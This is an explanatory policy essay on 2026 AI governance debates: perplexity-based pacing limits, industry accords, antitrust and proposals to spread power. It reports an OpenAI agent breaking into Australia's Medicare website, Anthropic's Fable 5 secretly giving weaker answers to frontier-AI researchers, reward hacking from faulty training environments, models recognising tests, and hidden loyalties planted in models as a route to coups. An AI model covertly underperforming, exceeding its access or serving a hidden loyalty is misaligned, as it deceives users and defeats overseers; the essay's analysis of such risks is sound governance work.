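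OpenAI was less open to stopping in 2023, when Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued in "Governance of superintelligence" that preventing superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime" and might fail even then. That position is compatible with the new proposal, since a company can believe that nobody could enforce a worldwide ban and still offer to stop at an agreed point. But the earlier argument also applies to the new proposal, because a limit among a few laboratories does not bind anyone else who learns to build the same systems.

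The suggested yardstick comes from Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token, or short piece of text, in an enormous collection of documents. To measure perplexity, researchers give the model text that it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. If those probabilities are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

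loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*, and perplexity = e^loss.

Suppose a passage has three tokens and the model assigned them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08) / 3 = 1.39, and the perplexity is e^1.39, or 4. This means the model's uncertainty was, on average, equivalent to a choice among four equally likely options. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

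OpenAI measures its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training. The loss figures for past models in this table come from The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The last two columns are calculated from those figures, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Point on OpenAI's scale | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
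|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 40% |
| Models begin to solve open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

Pachocki favours perplexity as a measure because he thinks surprising new abilities mainly come from better prediction. Perplexity also remains informative after models have mastered an ordinary test. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, agrees that it has held up well while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Better training methods would gradually weaken the compute ceilings in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, but they would not weaken a perplexity limit.

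In the central part of OpenAI's proposal, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), developers would promise not to cross a first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example is a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects existing audits to become less effective as models get better at recognising tests.

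There may be little time to agree on a number. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the new one. The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the sudden acceleration is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test text is small.

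Perplexity also fits Altman and Brockman's aim less well than they suggest. Language models have predicted the next token better than people for years, even when they were much worse at most other mental work. A perplexity score therefore cannot measure how far a model exceeds human ability at planning, persuasion or research. Pachocki does not know which abilities will appear at 0.70, so any limit would be a guess about the score at which models become dangerous.

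### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which developers reward a model for good results on tasks such as writing code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same perplexity, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of general capability. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply, also compares GPT-4.5 with o3. GPT-4.5 has a lower perplexity but scores only 137 on the index, against 149 for o3, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped the weaker model first.

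Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so a limit slightly below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly everything the company achieved in that time. This is a strong objection to using perplexity alone, but Pachocki proposed "perplexity and other measurements", and pretraining has improved quickly since GPT-5.3.

Kaplan also thinks developers could easily game the measure by changing their training methods to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, write that developers could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would do badly on any test text containing that letter. If one token in 500 contained a Z and the model gave each of these a probability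 of one in a million, its loss would rise by about 0.028, equivalent to more than a year of progress at the pre-2026 rate. An inspector with access to the training data would probably notice this trick, but subtler ones would be harder to catch.

Even honest laboratories could not compare their scores directly, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their average losses per token are 0.90 and 0.72, and a common limit of 0.76 would stop only the second. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so this problem would arise immediately. Researchers could correct for it by dividing the total loss by the number of characters, but each laboratory also tests its models on its own private code. A fair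 comparison would need one secret text, kept by an outside body.

Kaplan's last objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". A model that learns from rewards may learn to earn them in ways its developers did not intend. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and reports evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. The cap could therefore slow capability growth while making the resulting models harder to trust.

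Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides an estimate of how much progress would continue under a cap. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast as it did among the best open-weight models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If this also held for the leading laboratories, which Ivanov is unsure of, an advance that now takes a year would take about 23 months. The delay could well be shorter, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would move their researchers and chips to the methods that remained legal.

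Kaplan works for one of OpenAI's main competitors, but his figures for OpenAI's models are hard to dismiss, and he also published Anthropic's own loss curve. Alongside loss, he suggests tracking a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues similarly think a perplexity limit would be worth having, though weaker than other ways of slowing development, and that it could be one component of a better system. Several measures together are harder to game than one, but they also give companies more to dispute, since a model may pass one threshold and stay below the others.

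### Who would set the limits

According to The Rupture Brief, neither Pachocki nor Altman and Brockman provide for an outside check on the laboratories' scores. Since July, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning their own standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, reports that the companies intend to launch it by early 2027 and that Altman told employees they would have to create it without the government.

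The companies already signed one agreement at the White House on 29 September 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and President Trump also signed it. The companies promised "robust internal controls", an "independent external auditor" to check them, and a committee of each company's board to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (Hürriyet Daily News) notes that it is not legally enforceable.

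Görgen objects that no public authority receives the reports or can punish a company that breaks its promises. He has reason to doubt that companies will report bad news voluntarily. OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the website of Medicare, Australia's public health system, but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September. Defenders of the accord can reply that outside audits are better than none, and its text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws". Altman has also suggested using it as a basis to discuss perplexity limits. But for now, none of the promised steps would stop a company from training a model.

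The accord also does little about concentrated power. Trump said that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and that he would name someone to oversee it. An arrangement that brings the leading companies closer to a head of government, and keeps their audit reports from legislators and the public, could make it easier for the companies and that leader to form an alliance.

Companies that set limits together may also break competition law. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said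 that safety work did not need to wait for one.

The executives could argue that they were calling for public rules, since American law generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government to regulate them. That defence would not cover a private agreement to stop at a certain loss, because rivals would be promising one another not to sell a better product. A safety motive might not make the agreement legal either. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let a society of engineers forbid competitive bidding among its members, despite the society's argument that such bidding endangered public safety. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce found that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators. A limit set by Congress would avoid the problem, which is an advantage of Amodei's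 plan over a pact among laboratories.

### Whether limits would protect the present leaders

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). People who make this charge usually mean that large companies are asking for rules that they can easily afford to follow but newcomers cannot. If inspections and tests cost $100 million a year, for example, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.2% of it on them, while one with $1 billion would spend 10%.

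Amodei's supporters can answer that the rules would cover only frontier laboratories, so a start-up with an ordinary model would pay nothing, and that the waiting period would hold back most whichever company was improving fastest. This is a good answer for most small companies, but a weaker one for a newcomer that has just reached the frontier and has few customers to share the cost. A fair law might therefore base inspection fees on revenue.

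Suspicion of the companies' motives is still reasonable. Fortune (2026) reported that critics of OpenAI's policy proposals pointed to Brockman's donations to Leading the Future, a political group that lobbies for policies friendly to the AI industry. But Sacks's charge applies at least as well to the White House accord, under which the companies pay their own auditors and report to their own boards. Companies have more influence over rules they administer themselves than over a law that gives others the power to stop them.

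The effect of a limit on the leaders' advantage would depend on its design. Suppose one laboratory is three months ahead of another and both must stop at the same level of capability. The follower reaches that level three months after the leader, and the gap between their models disappears for as long as the limit holds. This benefits anyone who fears that one company will pull far ahead. A limit on perplexity alone would do less to close the gap, because the leader could keep improving its model through reinforcement learning.

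A waiting period that applied equally to everyone would make a lead matter less, but it would not shorten the lead, since the follower would have to wait too. If mandatory waits held a tenfold acceleration of research to threefold, a three-month lead would be worth nine months of progress at today's pace instead of 30. The follower could catch up if the rule defined "much stronger" as stronger than any model inspectors had already examined, because then only the leader would have to wait.

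Neither design would take away the leaders' data centres, customers or profits. A company barred from building a stronger model might instead spend the money on chips and on persuading ministries and hospitals to rely on its existing model, leaving it well placed when the limit rose. The leading laboratories would gain a further advantage if they decided among themselves when the safety milestone had been met, since they could wait until they were ready to move and their rivals were not.

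Competition with China complicates the case for limits. Axios reports that American laboratories and policymakers fear giving up the lead to Chinese developers, whose open-weight models are closing the gap. The employees who signed the July letter wanted an international framework for this reason. Without one, an American limit would be hardest to keep when it began to matter, with American companies at the limit and a Chinese rival about to reach it.

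## The case for spreading power instead of restricting the technology

Conditional limits would slow the leading companies without reducing the power they already have. Some people who worry about concentrated power would rather govern who holds it, and place few general limits on the technology. Their proposals include publishing models, breaking up companies, dividing command of robot armies, and organising the people whose writing trains AI.

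### Competition and openness

Supporters of permissionless innovation think anyone should be able to build and sell AI without first asking a regulator. Officials could then not use licences to favour their friends over their critics. But this approach leaves the distribution of power to the market, which has put most advanced chips and data centres in the hands of a few companies. People who favour openness because they fear concentrated power therefore usually want more than permissionless innovation.

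One option is to publish the weights of powerful models. Anyone who downloads one can keep running it even if the developer goes bankrupt or raises its prices, and the developer cannot secretly change how that copy behaves. Independent researchers can also examine the model, although finding a hidden loyalty among billions of weights is very hard.

Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, give two reasons why openness might not spread power. Closed models may stay ahead of open ones, and people may need capital to run open models or profit from them. Suppose one copy of a model needs eight H100 chips. A university with 800 chips could run 100 copies. Google, whose computing power equals about five million H100s, could run 625,000 copies of the same model, giving it 6,250 times as many AI workers.

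Publication is also voluntary, so a developer can stop once a model is worth more to it as a secret. And if AI greatly accelerated research, open models, which are now months behind the best closed ones, could fall much further behind.

Antitrust law could stop a company from buying its rivals or using its cloud business to exclude them. But it works slowly. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in 2020 and won in 2024, and in those four years OpenAI went from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. Davidson and colleagues add that American law allows a monopoly if the company does nothing anti-competitive, and that a chief executive could hide economic power in subsidiaries or allies' companies.

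A competition authority might do better by acting before anyone has a monopoly. Davidson and colleagues suggest encouraging independent firms to adapt other companies' models and sell access to them, and discouraging AI companies from designing their own chips. The second idea could backfire because Google's chips are one of the main alternatives to NVIDIA's, so discouraging them would strengthen NVIDIA, which already dominates the market.

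### Konwinski's research commons

Governments could also pay for computing power that researchers outside the big companies can use. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, argued for this in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (summer 2026), partly in response to a dispute over Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. A paragraph in the accompanying 319-page document revealed that the model would give deliberately weaker answers to people working on frontier AI, without telling them. Someone building the infrastructure to train a large model, for example, might get poor advice. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic justified the limits in the document by citing "the ability of recent models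 to accelerate their own development" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Researchers were furious. Jeremy Howard, who heads the non-profit research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was using its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Within about a day the company apologised and promised to make the limits visible by notifying users when Fable 5 passed a request to an older model. Anthropic said it had hidden the limits because users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so a hidden one can be narrower and quicker to release. The change let users know when they were getting less help, but it did not loosen the limits. Willison (2026) later wrote that it would have been much better to drop this kind of refusal entirely.

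Konwinski objects to more than the secrecy. He thinks the problem was that Anthropic's leaders "assumed the decision was theirs to make". He fears a "permissioned frontier", where a scientist can work on the most advanced AI only by joining one of a few private companies or getting their consent. He does not want openness regardless of the risks, and he accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. He proposes a research commons in which universities, companies and governments would share talent, models and enough computing power to work at the frontier.

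He compares this to the early Internet. Vint Cerf helped develop protocols that let different networks communicate, and Tim Berners-Lee designed the web so that anyone could build on it. Large telephone and computing companies had a strong incentive to create a closed system instead. The comparison supports his claim that a few early decisions can matter a great deal. But open protocols did not prevent power from concentrating, since Google built a monopoly on top of them. A protocol also costs almost nothing to copy, whereas training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars.

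Konwinski argues that openness also makes technology safer, because "safety is error correction". He points out that medicine and aviation improved when talented people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes. But both fields also restrict who may do what. Anyone may criticise an aircraft's design, but a regulator must certify the aircraft before it can carry passengers. His examples therefore support open research more strongly than open access to every model.

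He concedes that the commons would have less money than the largest laboratories, but hopes that scarcity will lead its researchers to ideas those laboratories overlook. Even if the commons never built the best model, it could train independent experts who understood such models well enough to audit them. But these experts would need access to the companies' models, and the companies could refuse unless the law required them to grant it. The governments that paid for the computers could also favour friendly researchers, so the commons would need independent managers and several sources of funding.

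### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, is a harder case for supporters of openness because its hacking abilities were plainly dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, it had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in critical software. In April 2026 the company gave eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software access to the model, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had an equally capable tool. The launch partners included Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft, NVIDIA and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

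The public probably benefited. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The company then extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

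The chosen companies benefited too. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already dominate cloud computing, and they could now secure their products with a tool that smaller competitors could not buy. A partner that scanned widely used open-source code might also learn about weaknesses in a rival's product before the rival did. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. The 200 or so chosen organisations would be at most 0.1% of that group, though many of them maintain software that everyone else uses.

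Davidson and colleagues recommend something close to Glasswing for models that are good at hacking, with people who protect critical systems getting access before others. But they also want several parties to monitor those early users, in case somebody quietly exploits a flaw instead of reporting it. In Glasswing, a private company wrote the criteria, applied them and ran the scheme. Its choices look sensible, but a less scrupulous company could use the same arrangement to reward its allies.

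The advantage may not last long. Anthropic expected many other companies to have equally capable models within six to twelve months. It also released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against hacking, nine weeks after launching Glasswing. Only a week before that release, it had written that no developer it knew of had strong enough safeguards. The American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours, so outsiders did not have to rely entirely on Anthropic's word that they were now strong enough.

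Handing the decision to a government does not automatically make it fairer. A June export-control order, for example, led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the safeguards. *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026) reports that select organisations then got Mythos back first; for a few days, officials had a say in which organisations were on the list.

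In its statement, Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases under a law with a transparent and fair process. The same law could cover restricted releases like Glasswing. It could require published criteria for access, let organisations appeal against a refusal, and make the restriction expire unless an independent body renewed it.

### Rules and audits inside laboratories and governments

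Even with more competition, a few people may control extremely powerful AI, so Davidson and colleagues want to limit what those people can do with it. Their first remedy is a set of rules that developers would build into their models and write into contracts with governments. Models would obey the law and refuse to help anyone evade a laboratory's security or plant a hidden loyalty in a model. Governments would not use AI for partisan purposes, and no single person could command enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. For example, a large group of weapons might act only on orders that several officers had approved, and a court could veto unlawful orders.

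These rules would stop a leader who simply ordered machines to do what soldiers had refused to do. Several independent teams could check them by trying to trick the model into helping with a coup. The rules are weaker against a plot of legal steps, because a model cannot easily tell preparations for a coup from ordinary lobbying, especially if the plotter spreads the work over hundreds of conversations. Davidson and colleagues therefore want laboratories to keep records and look for suspicious patterns. In an army, this could detect the problem too late, since a single wrong response might cause a catastrophe.

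Auditors would look for loyalties secretly planted in a model. In an experiment cited by the coup study, Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective. Teams that could study its training data discovered the objective, but a team that could only question the model did not. An auditor with only a customer's access is therefore poor protection. Auditors would also need the training code and the record of changes to it, which companies guard as trade secrets.

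Laboratories could make hidden loyalties harder to plant. Different teams could control different stages of training, so that a plotter would need accomplices in each team. After training, the laboratory could calculate a digital fingerprint of the model and store copies of the fingerprint in several places. If anyone later changed the model, its new fingerprint would not match the stored copies. These precautions have to work against the chief executive, who can normally demand access to anything. They would fail if one person's AI systems had already replaced the separate teams.

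Sharing access is meant to prevent any small group from having sole access to a powerful AI capability. Davidson and colleagues would share skill at political strategy with the public where possible, because it is mostly useful and a monopoly on it would be dangerous. They would share AI research abilities with employees and auditors, who could then recognise a sophisticated hidden loyalty in a model. They would not widely share the ability to design weapons, but several government bodies would oversee it. Legislators from all major parties would also receive reports on models that a laboratory used only internally, and independent auditors could compare those reports with records of who used the company's chips. These safeguards would fail if everyone with access answered to the same leader.

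Finally, governments would buy critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one hidden loyalty could not give a plotter control of an entire army. The protection depends on the number of suppliers. Suppose each supplier has an independent 2% chance of having a hidden loyalty to the same plotter, the suppliers equip equal shares of the army, and controlling 30% of it is enough for a coup.

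| Suppliers | Share each equips | Chance that at least one is compromised | Chance that the plotter controls at least 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 33% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 20% | 9.6% | 0.4% |

Going from one supplier to three makes a coup nearly three times as likely in this example, because any one of the three would be enough. With five, the plotter needs at least two, and the risk is about a fifth of the risk with one supplier. Real plotters might need less than 30%, since some past coups succeeded with a few battalions. The suppliers must also be independent. If all five used the same laboratory's AI to design their weapons, that laboratory could compromise every one. A procurement office would have to check which AI models each supplier used as well as who owned the company.

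A leader who wanted to seize power could try to remove these safeguards first. Davidson and colleagues reply that a leader would find it difficult to remove some of them alone. For example, a government cannot rewrite a contract without the supplier's consent, and legislators would resist losing information they were used to receiving. They also think many potential plotters would act only if an easy opportunity appeared. This seems plausible, so even imperfect safeguards could prevent some coups, but a determined head of government with a compliant supplier could probably get around them.

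### Cotra's two rules

Cotra is more concerned about a company whose AI becomes so strong that nobody else can resist it. Her first rule would require AI companies to let anyone buy any model they use internally. This would stop a company from building a private AI workforce far better than anything its customers, rivals or the government could hire. A third party would have to verify compliance by checking which models were running in the company's data centres.

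The rule conflicts with Glasswing if taken literally. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview while the public did not, so the company would have had to sell the model to criminals as well as hospitals, or stop using it. Lawmakers could let companies sell dangerous models only to vetted buyers, but somebody would have to vet them.

A company could also obey the rule in name only. It might set a price that few could afford, or sell a small amount of access and keep most of its chips. More subtly, it could sell a model but withhold some of its abilities. Anybody could buy Fable 5, for example, but not its full help with frontier AI research, the ability that would do most to extend a lead. The rule would therefore need to cover what outsiders can do with a model and how much of it they can use. It would also need a time limit, because companies have to test a model before they sell it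 and could draw out the testing.

Under Cotra's second rule, companies would have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. They would also need internal controls to stop the chief executive, or anyone else, from secretly training a model to do otherwise. This would protect a police force that relied on one company's AI, since the AI would not take the company's side in a dispute. A third party would again have to check compliance, with much the same access as an auditor looking for hidden loyalties.

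The second rule protects much better against a company than against a state, because a head of government who controlled the legislature could change the law. Obedient AI systems would then enforce the new law more faithfully than human officials might. This is a serious gap, because the most plausible routes to extreme power concentration involve heads of government. Some steps towards a coup may also be legal, so Davidson and colleagues want separate rules against them. And a model that obeyed local law in a dictatorship might have to report dissidents.

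### Resilience and institutional reform

Openness and internal checks would help little if the rest of society could not cope with powerful AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly. But they think the pace at which people and organisations change will determine how fast it transforms society. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where "normal" technologies include electricity and the Internet.

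Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, governments cannot rely on keeping these models away from dangerous people or on making the models well behaved. They need a broad set of defences, and Kapoor and colleagues think resilience, the most neglected of these, should become central.

Resilience, the ability to withstand an attack or failure and recover from it, reduces the power that somebody can get from a lead in AI. A company that can switch off a hospital's software has less leverage if the staff know how to work without it, and a plotter with an excellent hacking model achieves less if engineers have already fixed the flaws. An operator can test its resilience by switching off its AI for a day and seeing what stops working. But Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is becoming part of the core functioning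 of American critical infrastructure faster than safeguards against the risks are developing.

Kapoor and colleagues want to reform institutions as well as protect them. They give the example of medicine, where AI may discover drugs faster but clinical trials would still take years. They ask how to make the trials faster and more efficient, while some people stop at pointing out the delay. A similar approach could strengthen checks on power. For instance, a court that now takes months to review a government decision could set up a panel to hear urgent challenges to automated orders within a day.

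Reform could also remove a check on power by accident. Soldiers and election officials are useful partly because they can refuse improper orders. A government that automated vote counting might get faster results but lose the officials who would have exposed a fraud. Kapoor and colleagues criticise people who want to preserve existing professions and procedures for their own sake, but protecting society against a seizure of power may mean keeping people in some jobs that machines could do more cheaply.

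The argument also depends on human organisations slowing down the person seeking power as much as everyone else. Today they do, because even a company with an outstanding model has to persuade customers, regulators and staff. A ruler who had automated the army and the civil service could avoid many of those delays, while courts and opposition parties would still face them. Kapoor and colleagues report that in their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that frontier AI agents produced. This is some evidence against the most sudden scenarios, but it could soon be out of date, and the team plans to repeat the tests as models improve.

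In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose a more ambitious reform, which would treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth centre of power alongside people, the state and enterprises, with checks and balances among all four. They stress that this classification describes the systems' effects and does not make them persons. The idea may help regulators notice changes that nobody planned, such as thousands of hiring systems rejecting the same applicants. In a deliberate power grab, however, it could distract from the person giving the orders.

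### Bargaining over the data that trains AI

Vincent and colleagues would give more power to the people whose work goes into AI. They start from an old problem in economics, that information is expensive to produce but almost free to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. Copyright, secrecy and the difficulty of extracting useful ideas from a mass of text have helped producers earn something anyway. AI makes that extraction much easier. A newspaper may spend a year on an investigation, and an AI company can use the findings to answer millions of questions without paying for them.

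In the worst case, only organisations large enough to exploit new information privately would have a reason to produce it. They could use it to grow further, until a very small number of owners held most of the capital. Vincent and colleagues call this a "capital singularity".

They propose that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users form associations to negotiate with AI companies. One writer who withdraws a few articles has no effect on a model, but an association representing most of a country's journalists might have one. It could bargain over payment and over how companies use the data, for example by licensing articles for a search assistant but not for a propaganda system.

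Newspapers that agree on a common price may be acting as a cartel under competition law, so Vincent and colleagues want governments to create "safe harbours" that make such bargaining legal. AI companies that agree to slow down together face the same legal risk. Associations would also need auditors with access to training data to find out what a model had learned from, and better methods for estimating how much each source contributed.

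Bargaining could still help the largest companies, because a flat fee for data, like a fixed inspection cost, would burden newcomers most. Charging a share of revenue would avoid this.

A deeper difficulty is that companies already have models trained on decades of human writing. An association can withhold only what its members produce from now on, and companies may buy from people who have not joined. Developers can also improve models through reinforcement learning, which requires less new human text. Data bargaining will probably work best for information that AI companies cannot easily get otherwise, such as current news or medical records, and it gives people leverage only while companies need their data.

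### Whether sharing AI would help attackers

The main objection to spreading AI is that it gives more people the means to attack. Suppose one person in a million is both willing and able to use a certain model for a major attack. If 10,000 people had access, there would be about a 1% chance that at least one of them would be such a person. If 100 million had access, there would probably be about 100 such people.

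If twenty rival organisations have a dangerous capability instead of one, there is much less risk that one will dominate. Extending access from those twenty to 100 million people reduces that risk only a little further, while adding most of the attackers. For the most dangerous capabilities, giving access to a moderate number of independent, carefully vetted organisations may therefore be better than keeping them secret or publishing them. Davidson and colleagues recommend roughly this. This approach would not work if the organisations colluded or one authority could cut them all off.

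Supporters of wider access reply that attackers will get powerful models anyway, so it is better to prepare defenders first. This argument is strong for software, because a company can send a patch to millions of computers within days, although Anthropic says checking and fixing flaws has become the bottleneck. It is much weaker for biological weapons, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes months at best. Publishing the weights of a model that could help someone make such a weapon would be especially risky, because nobody can recall the copies.

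A second objection is that sharing tightens the race between companies. Cotra considers keeping several companies at the same level, but notes that close competition leaves less time to make AI safe and that the balance would be hard to engineer. Her own rules partly avoid the problem, since a company can sell access to a model without handing over its weights or training methods. But rivals could still learn from the model. Vincent and colleagues point out that laboratories already try to train their models on the output of leading ones.

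Restricting access does not necessarily slow the race either. Howard's complaint about Fable 5 was that Anthropic limited other people's frontier research while continuing its own, so AI would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow. A lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses the extra time for safety. A limit on every company could provide that time without protecting anyone's lead, so people who want to spread power may have good reason to support conditional limits too.

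Several measures for spreading power are narrow bans. Davidson and colleagues would forbid anyone to plant a hidden loyalty or to command too many weapons alone, and Cotra would forbid companies from using models that they don't offer to others. To enforce these rules, governments would need trained auditors and access to confidential information, which supporters of anticipatory governance already want them to have. Davidson and colleagues say that the safeguards must be in place by the time AI can give real help to a coup. Contracts are a practical place to start, because a government that already buys AI can demand audits and use several suppliers without waiting for a new law.

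## Whether a ban or a strong regulator would itself concentrate power

Rules against hidden loyalties need auditors, and a ban on superintelligence needs inspectors and prosecutors. The first disagreement between the positions is whether the people who command these officials would themselves become the danger. Heads of government are involved in the most likely routes to extreme power concentration, so a remedy that strengthens them could do more harm than good.

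### The objection to prohibition

A government cannot enforce a ban without knowing who owns powerful chips and what runs on them. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, officials would also interview researchers and track where they work. A government could use the same information against a company, newspaper or opposition party that relied on the data centres it inspected.

A vague ban adds to this power. If a law arguably covers models already on sale, as Reason says of the Sanders and Casar bill, a prosecutor can choose which company to charge.

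Somebody would also decide which laboratories to exempt from a ban, and that exemption would be more valuable than permission that every laboratory has. If four of five laboratories have to stop building powerful systems, the fifth has a monopoly and owes it to whoever signed the exemption. National defence would be an easy reason to grant one.

A government might not need an exemption, because it could break the rules in secret. Armies and intelligence agencies have secret budgets and guarded sites, and the Soviet Union hid a biological weapons programme. These same agencies would also supply much of the evidence about other people's violations.

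Finally, a ban that binds only some countries lets the others take the lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that the most advanced Chinese company is about six months behind the American leaders. If the United States stopped for two years and China continued at the same pace, China would be about 18 months ahead.

### How supporters of a ban reply

Supporters propose to address the fear of secret projects through symmetrical verification, in which American and Chinese inspectors monitor sites in both countries. Each government would have a strong motive to catch the other cheating. This protects the two governments from each other better than it protects everyone else. If both wanted an exemption for their armed forces, they could agree on one without a vote by their citizens or other countries.

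Another reply is to allow governments no exemptions. ControlAI's draft bill would do this in Britain by binding the Crown. Such a rule would stop a government from granting itself the most dangerous favour, an exemption, but a government with a parliamentary majority could later repeal the rule.

Supporters can also point out that the power to stop a project is much narrower than the power to carry one out. An official who can shut down a data centre still needs other people's cooperation to govern, whereas a ruler with a loyal superintelligence would not. Most of the monitoring would cover a few thousand specialists and some very large buildings, not the whole population, although it would have to expand if training became much cheaper.

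The relevant comparison is therefore with the risk of concentration from an unrestricted race. Suppose, for illustration, that a race has a 10% chance of ending in extreme power concentration. Suppose also that the chance is 2% under a ban that holds, because officials might abuse their enforcement powers, and 30% under a ban that a secret project defeats, because the project has no competitors. If the ban fails one time in five, the total risk is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30% = 7.6%, which is lower than the race's 10%. If it fails one time in three, the total risk is 11.3%, which is higher.

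With these numbers, the ban is safer if its chance of failure is below about 29%. Doubling the danger from abusive officials lowers that threshold to 23%, while doubling the danger from a secret project lowers it to 14%. Undetected cheating may be a more serious problem than surveillance, which critics of a ban often emphasize.

### The same test for regulators

A regulator that lets companies build advanced AI has more discretion over how to treat each company than it would under a ban. For example, Winter and Bullock recommend flexible definitions, which could let an official redraw a threshold to cover a critic's company but not a friend's.

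Licensing gives officials even more influence, because a company has to seek approval for every new model. A company waiting for approval might soften its model's answers about the president, or hand over users' records, without being asked. Licences can also protect incumbents, a charge David Sacks made against Amodei's plan.

Regulators also depend on companies for information, so an official and a company that needs the official's approval each have a reason to keep the other happy. This could start an alliance between a head of government and a leading laboratory.

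A ban without exceptions leaves officials much less to trade than a licensing system in which they decide case by case, so it is safer by this test. A law that only requires companies to publish information is safer still, but it does the least to stop a company from pulling far ahead.

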